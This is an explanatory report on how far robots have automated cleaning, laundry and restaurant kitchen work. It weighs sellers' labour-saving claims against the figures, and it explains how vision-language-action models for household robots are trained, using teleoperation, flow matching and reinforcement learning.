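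Most owners have to pick things up off the floor before the robot can clean it. Roborock tried to fix this by giving the Z70 a folding arm that lifts small objects and drops them in a box. It can handle rolled-up socks, crumpled tissues and slippers, but BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* lists many exceptions. The arm is rated to lift 300 grams. It may miss a sock that is lying flat, has trouble with black or shiny things, and won't pick up fabric from a carpet. The robot can't climb over a threshold while holding something.

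RTINGS found that the arm on Roborock's Saros Z70 vacuum often failed even with objects it was supposed to recognise, and that Roborock had shrunk the dustbin to make room for it. Each movement of the arm uses about 1% of the battery. Rose, in *Roborock Saros Z70 Review*, for the technology site Gizmodo, called the arm "a swing and a miss". Roborock's competitor Mova released a $1,300 vacuum without a gripper in August 2026. Its mop pad slides out 17 centimetres to reach into corners and between chair legs, according to Davis (2026), in *This Robot Vacuum Has a Brush and Mop Pad*. Extending a mop pad is a more modest aim than adding an arm, and it avoids having to identify objects and work out how to hold them.

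### Shop floors, toilets and windows

Robotic floor scrubbers are the commercial version of the robot vacuum and the most widespread machines that do a paid cleaner's work. They lay down water, scrub with rotating brushes and suck up the dirty water. Walmart ordered them for well over a thousand stores in 2019. An employee drove the machine round a new route once, and the robot then repeated it. People still fill and drain the tanks, move obstacles and clean the edges.

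Makers reported selling more than 25,000 professional cleaning robots in 2024, up 34%, according to IFR. Cleaning was again the third-largest use of professional service robots in 2025, behind logistics and hospitality, and floor cleaning was the main application. American employers reported about 3.1 million maids and janitors in 2025, more than 120 for every professional cleaning robot sold worldwide in 2024.

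Toilets are much harder to clean than floors because their dirty surfaces are curved, wet and at different heights. The start-up Somatic, founded in 2020, rents out a robot that moves around commercial bathrooms, sprays disinfectant and vacuums the floor. Paul reports in *These bathroom-cleaning bots won’t replace human janitors any time soon* that an employee in Somatic's office sets up the robot by cleaning a virtual copy of the bathroom, and the robot then follows that plan. This works because bathroom fixtures stay in place, unlike shoes left on a floor.

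Somatic's chief executive concedes that people still have to restock paper and soap and take out the rubbish. A critic interviewed by Paul pointed out that the demonstration video showed only clean bathrooms and that the robot never touched the sinks. Spraying clean toilets on schedule is useful, but caretakers are needed mainly to clean dirty ones.

Hytron, a competing robot from the Singaporean company Primech, finished its first commercial trials in September 2024, according to The Robot Report's *Primech launches upgraded bathroom cleaning robot* (2025). Primech says the robot can mop floors, open doors and clean toilets and mirrors. *Mobile Manipulation Robot for Toilet Cleaning* (Kondhalkar, 2026) describes a two-armed robot, still at the research stage at the University of Hamburg, that is meant to use ordinary cleaning utensils under the control of a neural network that turns images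 and instructions into movements.

Window-cleaning robots have sold well by cleaning only flat glass. A typical model holds on by suction and wipes the pane while attached to a safety cord, and someone then has to carry it to the next window. Shipments rose by 70.4% in 2025, according to IDC, partly because of high-rise living in China. Larger machines clean office towers. In New York, Skyline Robotics has mounted a robot arm on the kind of platform that usually carries window cleaners down the side of a building. Wage comparisons leave out the safety a worker gains by no longer having to hang off a skyscraper.

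### Hotel rooms

Hotels have had robots in their corridors for more than a decade. Delivery robots take towels and toothbrushes to guests' doors, and some hotels use robot vacuums on carpets. A housekeeper may run one in a guest's room while she makes the bed.

No machine in regular use makes beds. Stripping a bed means finding the edges of a crumpled sheet, checking for a guest's phone or pyjamas, and pulling the sheet free without dragging the mattress along. Remaking it means stretching a fitted sheet over four corners, and tightening each corner tends to undo the last. Most current uses of humanoid robots, which might seem suited to this work, remain specialised and often need a remote human operator, according to the IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025.

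### Laundries and the folding problem

Industrial laundries automated the middle of the process long ago. In a large plant, a tunnel washer washes and rinses batches of linen as they move through a row of compartments, a press squeezes out the water, and conveyors carry the linen to the dryers. Other machines iron and fold sheets far faster than a person could. Much of the remaining handwork comes before washing and after drying, when the cloth is in a heap. Workers sort the dirty linen, and later they find the corners of each clean sheet and clip them to a feeder, which spreads the sheet flat for the ironer.

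Robots have started to do some of this handling. The Danish company Inwatec sells robots that pull dirty items one by one from a pile, along with X-ray scanners that find pens and other objects left in pockets. The German start-up sewts sells a robot that picks up towels and feeds them to a folding machine. A hotel's towels come in a few known sizes, and the laundry handles thousands of them a day, so a robot can be worthwhile even if it only handles towels.

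Household laundry is hard for robots to handle because cloth changes shape. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a coffee cup, but a T-shirt can crumple in endless ways, and its folds usually hide most of it. In 2010, a two-armed robot at the University of California, Berkeley, picked up and folded all 50 towels in a test, none of which it had seen before, taking an average of about 25 minutes per towel.

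Two companies tried to sell folding machines to households before robots could fold laundry quickly. FoldiMate, a company with Israeli founders, designed a machine about the size of a large washing machine, with a target price of around $1,000. The owner had to clip each garment to the front by hand, and rollers and folding plates then folded it. The design resembled an industrial folder, and the owner, like the workers who feed those machines, still had to find the right parts of the cloth and hold them up. It couldn't fold socks or large sheets. FoldiMate demonstrated prototypes at trade shows for several years but closed without bringing the machine to market.

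Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized machine from the Japanese company Seven Dreamers, was meant to fold and sort laundry automatically. The owner dropped clean clothes into a drawer, and robot arms inside picked them up, identified them with cameras, then folded and sorted them. A single T-shirt took five to ten minutes, so a full load could take most of the night. The planned price was about $16,000. At a trade show in 2018, the machine jammed on a reporter's black T-shirt, apparently because its cameras couldn't detect it. Seven Dreamers went bankrupt in 2019.

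Laundroid was slow and expensive because it automated the difficult part of the job, which FoldiMate left to a person so that it could work quickly. Most of their successors use general-purpose robotic arms with software that learns to fold from examples. One is Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot for homes made by the Californian start-up Weave Robotics, whose staff can intervene remotely when it makes a mistake.

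### A housekeeper's tasks, one by one

*Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners*, an entry in the U.S. Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine database, lists housekeepers' tasks and scores the importance of each. The highest-scoring tasks are keeping carts and storage areas stocked and tidy (86), carrying linen and supplies (85) and cleaning rooms and other areas (84). The table compares tasks from the database with the machines that do them as of December 2026. It leaves out machines that exist only as research projects or demonstrations.

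| Task | What machines do in regular use | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep carts and storage areas stocked and tidy | Nothing | All of it |
| Carry linen, towels and supplies | Delivery robots carry small loads along corridors | Loading, unloading and putting things away |
| Clean rooms, corridors, toilets and other areas | Robots clean open floors; a few spray toilets | Beds, sinks, surfaces and clutter |
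| Sweep, scrub, wax or polish floors | Robot vacuums and scrubbers do most open floor | Stairs, corners, tanks and rescues |
| Clean carpets, upholstery and curtains | Robot vacuums clean open carpet | Carpet edges, sofas and curtains |
| Empty bins and take out rubbish | Nothing | All of it |
| Wash windows, walls, ceilings and woodwork | Window robots clean flat panes | Moving the robot, and everything that isn't glass |
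| Dust and polish furniture | Nothing | All of it |
| Disinfect equipment and supplies | Sterilisers treat equipment; ultraviolet robots treat some hospital rooms | Wiping off the dirt first, loading |
| Hang curtains and dust blinds | Nothing | All of it |
| Deliver cots, ironing boards and spare beds | Delivery robots bring small items only | Anything bulky |
| Polish silver | Nothing | All of it |

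Machines come close to finishing only one of these twelve tasks, cleaning the floors. They do nothing for five others, including the one with the highest score. Most of the gaps involve picking up objects or working on surfaces that aren't flat, which a robot vacuum doesn't have to do because it stays on the floor.

The scores in the table measure importance, not time, so they can't show what share of a housekeeper's day machines could save. Suppose a hotel housekeeper cleans 14 rooms in an eight-hour shift and spends four minutes vacuuming each one. If she needs a minute per room to set down and collect a robot vacuum, it saves her 42 minutes, or about 9% of the shift. A hotel with twelve housekeepers could then clean the same number of rooms with eleven, or keep all twelve and ask each to clean one more room.

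### How much work the machines save

Sellers quote much larger savings. Somatic says its robot can do a janitor's job for barely a third of the wage. Paul puts that wage at less than $34,000 a year, so the robot would cost about $11,000. But the comparison is misleading if the customer still needs someone to restock the paper, empty the bins and clean the sinks. A fair comparison would set the robot's price against the wages for the hours the customer no longer has to pay for.

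Makers of robotic floor scrubbers often report how many hours their machines have run. These totals overstate the labour saved if the robot works more slowly than a person or cleans a floor more often than before. The time staff spend filling tanks and freeing stuck machines also has to be subtracted. A convincing study would compare staff hours and floor cleanliness in similar buildings with and without robots, but such studies are scarce.

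Research in homes is more independent of sellers, but it also doesn't establish how much time the robots save. In a Swiss study published in 2013, Julia Fink and colleagues gave robot vacuums to nine households and recorded over six months how people used them and how their cleaning habits changed. Six months is long enough for the novelty to wear off, but nine households are too few to estimate how many hours a typical owner saves.

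There is little good evidence on what happens to staff. Companies that buy cleaning robots usually say that employees will move to more useful work, and Walmart said much the same about its scrubbers. In 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that workers at a Walmart in Marietta, Georgia, had nicknamed their new robot scrubber Freddy, after a janitor the store had let go shortly before the machine arrived.

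## Robots in restaurant kitchens and dining rooms

Restaurant chains provide better evidence than cleaning companies do of how much paid work a machine saves, because they know what each kitchen spends on staff and listed chains publish some of the figures. They also have good reason to try machines, since labour costs are a median of 36.5% of sales in American full-service restaurants, according to an industry figure in PYMNTS's *Wonder’s Robot Cooks Circles Around Every Human on the Line* (2026).

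### Why automation began at single stations

A professional kitchen divides its work among stations, such as a grill, a fryer and a counter where staff assemble orders. Each station has fixed equipment and a short list of ingredients, so an engineer can build a machine for the fryer that only has to recognise the ingredients used there. The restaurant can keep its layout and menu, and a cook can take over if the machine breaks down.

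Few people in a small kitchen work at only one station. Suppose three people run a burger restaurant on a quiet afternoon, and one of them spends 40% of her time frying. A robot that does 90% of the frying frees 36% of her time, or 12% of the crew's. She still has other work to do, so the restaurant gains only if two people can manage all the remaining work, or if three can now serve more customers. Faster frying won't let them serve more customers if orders are already piling up at the assembly counter.

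Small businesses also have little labour to save. *Meet your new robot fry cooks* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a calculation by MIT and IBM researchers for a bakery that pays five workers $48,000 each. An AI system that took over visual inspection, 6% of their work, would save about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. A chain can spread the development cost over hundreds of identical kitchens, which is why most serious attempts have involved chains.

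### A robot at the fryer

Miso Robotics, a Californian start-up founded in 2016, built its robot arm Flippy to turn burgers and later moved it to the fryer. The arm lowers baskets of frozen food into the oil, lifts them out when the time is up and empties them. Staff keep it supplied, pack the food and look after the oil. According to Rogelberg, the third version can fry and portion more than 40 menu items and cuts employees' contact with the equipment by 90%. Fry stations are hot and messy, and restaurants struggle to keep staff there. Replacing an hourly worker costs a restaurant more than $2,700.

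Flippy has hardly spread, however. Rogelberg reports that Miso had 17 units in restaurants around the end of 2023 and 14 at the end of 2025. In a June 2025 press release on Business Wire, Miso gave a figure of 20 locations, which is hard to reconcile with the later count unless it removed several robots or counted sites differently. White Castle, Miso's main customer, has said it wants Flippy in a third of its 350 restaurants. The existing machines do get used, and had fried more than five million baskets by March 2026, according to Fast Casual's *Miso Robotics’ Flippy Fry Station robot surpasses 5M baskets* (2026).

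A restaurant pays about $5,000 a month for Flippy, which Miso's chief executive, Rich Hull, calls less than the cost of "the equivalent human". Whether that is true depends on how many hours of work the robot replaces. The annual fee of $60,000 would cover 4,000 hours at the median American fast-food wage of $15 an hour, or 11 hours a day with no days off. If wages and payroll taxes came to $20 an hour, the robot would have to replace about eight hours of work a day to break even. A busy restaurant that fries through the night might have that much work for it, but a lunch counter would not. Miso advertises more than $75,000 a year in new profit per location, according to QSRweb, but that figure includes higher output and fewer injuries as well as lower labour costs.

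Miso loses money even at $5,000 a month. Miso Robotics' *Form C-AR* (2026), its annual report to investors, lists 2025 revenue of $514,798, cost of goods sold of $1.43 million and a net loss of $19.5 million. The company had 45 employees, about three for every robot in a restaurant. Hull says an arm that cost $80,000 to produce five years ago now costs 80% less. If so, the arm is no longer the main expense, and Miso's investors are paying part of White Castle's frying costs.

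### One order through a bowl line

The American salad chain Sweetgreen automated the assembly of a whole meal. Its Infinite Kitchen replaces the counter where a row of employees each add a few ingredients to a bowl.

Before customers arrive, staff wash and chop vegetables, roast chicken and cook grains in batches, then load the food into dispensers above a conveyor. A customer orders by phone or at a kiosk, and software turns the order into a list of portions. *Marc Lore's robots make 500 burrito bowls an hour* (Gerut, 2026) describes how an empty bowl moves along the conveyor and spins on a turntable while the ingredients drop in. The hot ingredients are already hot when dispensed, because cooking to order would slow the line down. At the end of the conveyor, an employee adds anything too delicate for a dispenser, checks the bowl and hands it over.

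| Stage | What the line does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Nothing | Wash, chop and cook ingredients |
| Dispensing | Drops measured portions into the bowl | Refill dispensers and clear blockages |
| Heating | Keeps cooked food warm | Cook it in batches beforehand |
| Assembly | Moves and turns the bowl | Add delicate toppings, deal with special requests |
| Hand-over | Keeps track of each order | Check, bag and hand over the food |
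| Cleaning | Very little | Empty and wash the parts that touch food |

The line does the most repetitive part of the job and leaves people most of the work before and after it. Vimal (2025) similarly describes staff in these restaurants as concentrating on hospitality and fresh food preparation. Like a robot vacuum, the line works well because someone has already put everything where it needs to be.

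A dedicated line also ties a restaurant to one type of food. Sweetgreen began testing wraps in January 2026, and by the third quarter customers were moving towards them, according to Fast Casual's *Sweetgreen sales slip again in Q3, October comps turn positive* (2026). A bowl line might portion the filling, but someone still has to press the tortilla and roll it.

### Sweetgreen's robots and their sale to Wonder

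The technology came from Spyce, a start-up whose founders had opened a Boston restaurant with a row of rotating woks in 2018. Sweetgreen bought Spyce in 2021 for about $70 million and opened the first Infinite Kitchen near Chicago in 2023, according to Restaurant Business. Fortune (2024) reported that the equipment cost roughly $500,000 per restaurant. The restaurants that had it made a profit margin of 28% in early 2024, ten percentage points above the chain's average.

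That margin excludes the cost of the machine, because Sweetgreen calculates restaurant profit before depreciation. Spread over ten years, the machine's $500,000 cost is about 2% of an average restaurant's annual sales of $2.7 million, so deducting it would leave most of the ten-point advantage. But there were only a handful of these restaurants at the time, all in the suburbs, where the chain's other restaurants may also have done better than average.

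The line can make 500 bowls an hour, according to Gerut. Marc Lore, the chief executive of the food-delivery company Wonder, guesses that a person could make 30 or perhaps 45. These figures compare a whole line with one person, and few restaurants need the line's full capacity for long. If an average order costs $15, a typical Sweetgreen restaurant sells just under 500 a day, which the line could make in an hour. Its speed is valuable at lunchtime, when slow service loses customers, but one or two people could keep up with demand for much of the day.

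Sweetgreen sold Spyce to Wonder on 29 December 2025 for $100 million in cash and Wonder shares valued at $86.4 million. It still uses Spyce's Infinite Kitchen machines, which it now buys from Wonder. In June 2026, 35 of its 287 restaurants had them, according to Sweetgreen's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The chain expects only about ten net openings in 2026, roughly half with an Infinite Kitchen, and about half as many openings in 2027, Fast Casual reports. Falling sales explain this slowdown better than any fault in the machines. Sales at established restaurants were down 6.4% in the third quarter, partly because an outbreak of food-borne illness had put people off salads.

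Wonder runs 26 restaurant brands out of shared kitchens. In June 2026, Lore expected the first Infinite Kitchen to be installed in one of these kitchens the following month. The company plans 50 to 100 installations in 2027, according to PYMNTS. A spokesperson told Food On Demand that it also hopes to extend the automation to fryers, ovens and woks.

Lore told Gerut that three people could run all 26 brands late at night, with one answering calls, one finishing dishes and one handing food to drivers. But Wonder had not yet installed its first bowl line when he said this. The company prepares much of its food in central kitchens, so a small late-night crew would depend partly on work other people had done there earlier.

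### Avocados, chips and woks

Chipotle, a much larger chain, has tried machines for separate tasks. In 2022 it began testing Chippy, a version of Miso's robot for frying tortilla chips. In 2023 it presented the Autocado, which cuts avocados in half and removes the stones and skins. An employee loads the fruit and later mashes it by hand with the other ingredients. In September 2024 Chipotle, which then had more than 3,500 restaurants, put an Autocado in one Californian restaurant and a bowl-assembly line from the start-up Hyphen in another.

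Hyphen's automated line fits underneath an ordinary serving counter. It fills bowls for online orders while employees at the counter serve the people in the queue and make the burritos. This suits a chain that wants to automate some of its orders without rebuilding its restaurants or changing what customers see. It also limits the possible savings, because the chain still needs the employees at the counter.

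Automatic woks heat food, which bowl lines do not. A typical model is a rotating drum, similar to a small cement mixer, heated by a gas flame or an induction coil. A worker tips in a tray of pre-cut ingredients when a prompt appears on a screen, and pumps add measured amounts of oil and sauce. When the dish is ready, the drum empties on to a plate and rinses itself. The worker spends only a few seconds on each dish, so one person can look after several woks. Chinese restaurant chains and canteens have adopted these machines, and the online retailer JD.com opened a takeaway kitchen in Beijing in July 2025 with robots doing the stir-frying.

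Wok chefs are skilled and comparatively well paid. An automated wok replaces their timing and arm strength, so a restaurant can instead hire someone less experienced to load ingredients and wash up. Such automation can reduce the number of good jobs in a kitchen while leaving much of the menial labour.

### Carrying plates and washing them

Most serving robots are stacks of trays on wheels. An employee in the kitchen puts plates on the trays and enters a table number, and the robot drives there using the same kind of mapping as a robot vacuum. It usually has no arms, so a waiter or the customer takes the plates off. The robot reduces how far waiters walk, and is most useful in large restaurants with level floors and wide aisles.

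The Japanese company Skylark, which runs several chains of family restaurants, had about 3,000 serving robots by the end of 2022. Many customers there order on a tablet, so carrying plates makes up a large part of the remaining service. The American chain Chili's tried serving robots in about 60 restaurants but stopped expanding the trial in 2022. Its waiters also take orders, answer questions and sell drinks, which the robots cannot do.

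Dishwashing was the first kitchen job to be automated successfully. Josephine Cochrane, an American inventor, patented a practical dishwasher in 1886 and sold early models to hotels and restaurants. Large canteens now use machines that wash, rinse and dry dishes on a conveyor. People scrape off the leftovers, load the racks and stack the clean plates, much as laundry workers handle linen before and after the tunnel washer.

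Dirty dishes are hard for robots to handle because they arrive in wet, greasy heaps with cutlery and napkins mixed in. Dishcraft, a Californian start-up, designed plates that its machine could hold with magnets. It later switched to collecting customers' dirty dishes and washing them at a central site. Both approaches made the work more uniform, but neither would help an ordinary restaurant with its own crockery and a small sink.

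### Restaurants that closed

Zume, founded in California in 2015, used robots to spread tomato sauce and put pizzas in the oven, while people added the toppings. It also fitted delivery trucks with ovens to finish the pizzas on the way, but the cheese slid around as the trucks moved. The Japanese investment group SoftBank invested $375 million in 2018. In January 2020 Zume stopped making pizza and cut 360 jobs. It then tried selling compostable packaging, and closed in 2023. The robots had automated some of the easier steps in making a pizza, which were never a large part of the cost of delivering one.

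Creator, a burger restaurant that opened in San Francisco in 2018, used a machine that sliced and toasted the bun, cut the vegetables, ground and cooked the beef, and assembled the burger. The restaurant shut during the Covid-19 pandemic, reopened, and later closed for good. Each new branch would have needed another elaborate machine, and a burger sells for only a few dollars.

Eatsa, also from San Francisco, looked automated because customers ordered on tablets and collected quinoa bowls from glass-fronted compartments, but human cooks made the food behind the wall. The company closed its last restaurants in 2019 and turned to selling its ordering technology. More recently, Chipotle founder Steve Ells opened Kernel, a vegan restaurant in Manhattan with a robot arm. Rogelberg reports that it closed within a year and became a sandwich shop that relied more on human staff.

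Automation makes a restaurant less able to survive a bad year. A manager can cut shifts when trade is slow, but a $500,000 machine costs the same however many people come in. Plenty of restaurants without robots fail too, and the pandemic would have hurt Creator even if people had made its burgers. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, told Rogelberg that restaurants need to redesign the whole system around robots to get the full benefit. Zume, Creator and Kernel all attempted that in one way or another. A good design may be necessary, but a restaurant also needs steady demand to pay for it.

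### General-purpose robots at a kitchen station

A newer approach is to put a general-purpose robot at an existing workstation and train it for the job. Robot.com, formerly the delivery-robot company Kiwibot, launched a wheeled humanoid called R-noid in June 2026. It packs orders, loads boxes and prepares workstations (Popa, 2026, *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*). The company had fewer than 40 in use, at about a dozen customers. R-noid runs on software from Physical Intelligence, which makes vision-language-action models. These neural networks turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.

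These robots trade some speed for flexibility. A bowl line can fill hundreds of bowls an hour because each dispenser has one job, while a two-armed robot has to reach for each item in turn. But the robot might pack salads at noon and stock shelves at four, and it might need only more training to make a new dish. If the restaurant closed, the owner could move the robot elsewhere, whereas half a million dollars' worth of conveyor and dispensers would be much harder to reuse.

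The best published results come from outside restaurants. Physical Intelligence (2026) reports that one of its models packed online orders at a warehouse for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy. If the percentage refers to time, a person had to help for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. The helpers work remotely, so some of the labour moves elsewhere. Mistakes would also be more serious in a kitchen than in a warehouse, because soup can spill and a robot that has touched raw chicken can make customers ill.

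Food factories may be a better place than restaurants to start using robots. PYMNTS's *Robot Arms Finally Crack the Meal Assembly Line* (2026) reports that Chef Robotics uses AI-guided arms to fill meal trays on production lines. Robots were long uneconomic for factories that make many recipes, because each recipe has its own mix of ingredients. Machine-learning software lowers the cost of switching between recipes. A factory can also keep an arm busy for a whole shift, which few restaurants can do.

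### How much kitchen labour the machines remove

Sweetgreen has published the most useful figures, although they measure labour costs, not hours. In an earnings call for the last quarter of 2024, the company said the Infinite Kitchen saved at least seven percentage points in labour costs compared with restaurants of similar age and sales. A year later it reported a saving of more than seven points, this time compared with restaurants of similar age, according to MarketBeat's *Sweetgreen Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026).

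These are percentages of sales. Labour costs were 28.9% of Sweetgreen's revenue in 2025, so a saving of seven percentage points cuts the labour cost of a bowl by about 24%. A restaurant with average sales would save about $187,000 a year, enough to pay for a $500,000 machine in under three years, before repairs and service fees.

A labour saving measured as a share of sales can overstate the cut in a restaurant's total wage bill if sales are also higher. Sweetgreen's automated restaurants sold more than the restaurants in the 2025 comparison. If they sold 10% more, a seven-point saving would cut their wage bill by only 17%, because preparing the extra food would take more staff time. The 2024 comparison matched restaurants on sales, so a quarter is a reasonable estimate of the cut for that year. That estimate could still be too high if newer restaurants usually spend more than 28.9% of their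 sales on labour. If the automated line mainly replaces people who earn less than the kitchen's average, the share of hours saved would be larger than the share of labour costs saved.

Sweetgreen also installs Infinite Kitchens largely where it expects them to pay off, so its other restaurants would probably save less. A 24% saving in 35 of 287 restaurants amounts to about 3% of the chain's labour costs if the restaurants are of similar size. That was too little to offset other pressures, and labour rose from 27.5% of Sweetgreen's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 29.2% a year later.

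## How a robot is trained to do many household tasks

Engineers can build a bowl line because they decide where every ingredient will be. They can't do this in a private kitchen, where a robot may have to handle any mug, any drawer handle and a dishcloth in any state. Companies that make general household robots therefore train a neural network on recordings of chores instead of relying on rules for particular objects. People make many of these recordings by steering a robot remotely. The companies hope the training will carry over to kitchens that are not in the recordings.

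### From a camera image to a movement

Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models, which Google introduced with RT-2 in July 2023. As Lee explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), Google took a large network that could already answer questions about pictures and trained it to output movements instead. An engineer would ask the network what the robot should do to move a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift, and attach the latest image from the robot's camera. The network returned eight numbers, which set where the gripper should go, how it should turn and how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated. One simple task could take dozens of cycles.

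The robot moved the can to Swift's photo even though she appeared in none of Google's robot recordings. The network could identify her from its earlier training on web data, and the recordings had taught it how to move a can. Household robots need both kinds of training. A company can't record a robot handling every object people keep at home, but most of those objects appear somewhere on the web.

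RT-2 was too slow for most housework. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster design from Physical Intelligence, the company whose software packs orders in warehouses. The robot has a camera at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the back. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes up to six recent frames from each camera, taken a second apart, along with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the "action expert", uses the result to produce the next 50 movements.

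Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, so each batch covers one second. A robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per movement, or 700 per batch. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements and then switches to a new batch based on newer images, so it can react if someone moves the mug it is reaching for. A data-centre chip takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute a batch, and the arms continue with the previous batch in the meantime.

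The instruction "clean the kitchen" is too vague to determine how the robot should move in the next second. Another network of the same design therefore breaks the job into steps and passes them on one at a time. The system can also generate a picture of what the cameras should show when the step is done, and refresh it every four seconds. The picture can show exactly how the gripper should hold a fridge handle, which is hard to describe in words. The image generator has 14 billion parameters and needs four data-centre chips of its own.

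### Copying a human operator

The movements in the training data come mostly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. Each moment of the recording is an example of what the operator did next, given the images and the instruction for the task. Imitation training adjusts the network until the movements it outputs resemble the operator's.

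Such data is slow to collect. According to Lee, Google took 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-2, using 13 robots in three test kitchens. That is roughly 20 demonstrations per robot per day.

Copying several people at once also raises a mathematical problem. Suppose half the operators reach round the left side of a mug and half round the right. A network that simply minimised its average squared distance from their movements would aim for the middle and hit the mug. Physical Intelligence's models avoid this with a method called flow matching, which trains the network to turn random noise into a movement. The computer takes the operator's movement a and mixes it with random numbers ω (omega):

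x = η·a + (1 − η)·ω

Here η (eta) is a number between 0, for pure noise, and 1, for the operator's actual movement. The network f receives this mixture x, along with the images and joint positions o and the instruction ℓ. Training then reduces the error

‖f(x, η, o, ℓ) − (a − ω)‖²

which is the squared difference between the network's output and the direction from the noise to the operator's movement. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the same objective with the sign reversed, which makes no practical difference.

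If a single joint's correct position is 0.8 and the random number is −0.4, then with η at 0.25 the mixture is −0.1. The network should output 1.2, the distance from −0.4 to 0.8. If it outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. In use, the robot has only the random number to start from, and π0.7 turns it into a movement in five steps. In this example, a perfectly trained network would add 0.24 at each step and end at 0.8.

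Different random numbers can lead to different movements. The arm may go round the left of the mug with one set of numbers and round the right with another, but it should rarely steer between the two and hit the mug.

### Why small errors grow

A network can copy its training data almost perfectly and still fail at a long chore. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the cup tilts. Skilled operators seldom tilt cups, so the recordings contain few examples of how to straighten one. The robot's next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong too, and may lead to a situation even less like those in its training data.

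Suppose a chore takes 200 movements, and the network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting each one wrong while the scene still resembles its training data. If the robot could recover from every error immediately, it would make an average of 0.2 wrong movements per chore. If every movement after the first error were also wrong, the average would be about 19. Real robots fall between these extremes, and training them to recover from errors can bring them closer to the lower figure.

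One way to teach a robot to recover from mistakes is to let it work until it gets into trouble and then have an operator take over. The recording of the intervention shows how to get out of the kind of situation the robot gets itself into. But Amin and colleagues point out that taking over is disruptive, that even experts do it inconsistently, and that such corrections don't make the robot any faster. A network that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators, and people are slower with a remote-controlled gripper than with their hands.

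### From familiar rooms to new homes

Karol Hausman, who had worked on RT-2, and four other Google roboticists left to co-found Physical Intelligence. Its first general model, π0, came out in October 2024. The company trained it on public data and on its own recordings of eight kinds of robot doing tasks such as clearing dishes, folding clothes, packing takeaway food and throwing out rubbish. A single network could now do fiddly jobs that had each needed a separate network before. But the tests took place in surroundings much like those in the training data, so they gave little evidence of how well π0 would work in a customer's house.

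Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes tests of wheeled robots in homes that were not in the training data, some of them furnished mock-ups. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from wheeled robots. The rest included recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, older data from various robots, and labelled pictures from the web. To find out what each source contributed, the company also trained versions of the model that each left out one source.

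| Training data | Cleaning tasks | Putting named, unfamiliar objects in a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without older data from various robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Web data made almost no difference to ordinary cleaning but helped a good deal when the robot had to find an unfamiliar kind of object. Data from other robots mattered more in both tests, even though some of those robots had one arm or couldn't move around. The percentages measure how much of a task the robot completed on average. A robot that puts eight of ten plates in the sink scores 80%, so a score of 83% does not mean it finished 83% of the kitchens.

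The company also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the robot did nearly as well in a new home as a version trained on data from that home. This suggests that a company selling household robots needn't send operators to record in each customer's kitchen. But the version trained on data from the test home made mistakes too, so adding more homes makes up for the robot's unfamiliarity with a room but doesn't fix the errors it would make anywhere.

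### Practice, and a memory

To reduce those remaining errors, Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6, a model from November 2025, on the robot's own attempts. It used reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to good results. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network then learns to estimate from the camera images how much longer the robot will need to finish, with a large penalty if it is heading for failure.

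The software uses these estimates to judge single movements within a long attempt. Suppose the network estimates that a half-folded shirt will take another 60 seconds. If the estimate one second later is 50, the robot has gained nine seconds more than expected, and the software labels the movement "positive". If instead the shirt slips and the estimate rises to 80, the robot has lost 21 seconds, and the label is "negative". The main network then trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is in use, the software always sets the label to "positive", which steers the robot towards the better movements.

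Amin and colleagues tested this on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for the hardest item of laundry, a button-up shirt, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. The robot had 200 seconds to take a T-shirt or a pair of shorts out of the basket and fold it. The Berkeley robot of 2010 needed about 25 minutes to fold a towel.

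These were prepared settings, with two arms mounted at a fixed workstation, and each task used a separately trained version of the model. The company also ran the robot in a new home, where it folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours without interruption, but one run isn't enough to establish a success rate.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised in two rounds of 300 attempts each. Each attempt lasted up to 200 seconds, so the practice took at most about 33 hours of robot time. That is little for a company that sells thousands of robots, but it would be a lot for a household that had to repeat it for every chore, especially as people still had to judge the results and set up the next attempt.

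A robot also needs to remember what it has already done. Most early models used only the current camera images, so if an arm blocked the view of a cup, the network had no record of the cup's position. Following a recipe requires a longer memory, because soup looks much the same before and after someone adds salt. Storing every image would be impractical, since three cameras that each save one image a second produce 2,700 images in 15 minutes, far too many for a network to process several times a second.

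*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that remembers recent and older events in different ways. The network receives a compressed video of the last several seconds, which helps when something is hidden or a grip has just failed. It records older events as short notes in ordinary language, such as which steps of a recipe are complete, and updates them as it works. This extends the robot's memory to 15 minutes. The company says this makes tasks of more than ten minutes possible, which is enough time to load a dishwasher but not to clean a whole house.

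### π0.7 and the meaning of a new task

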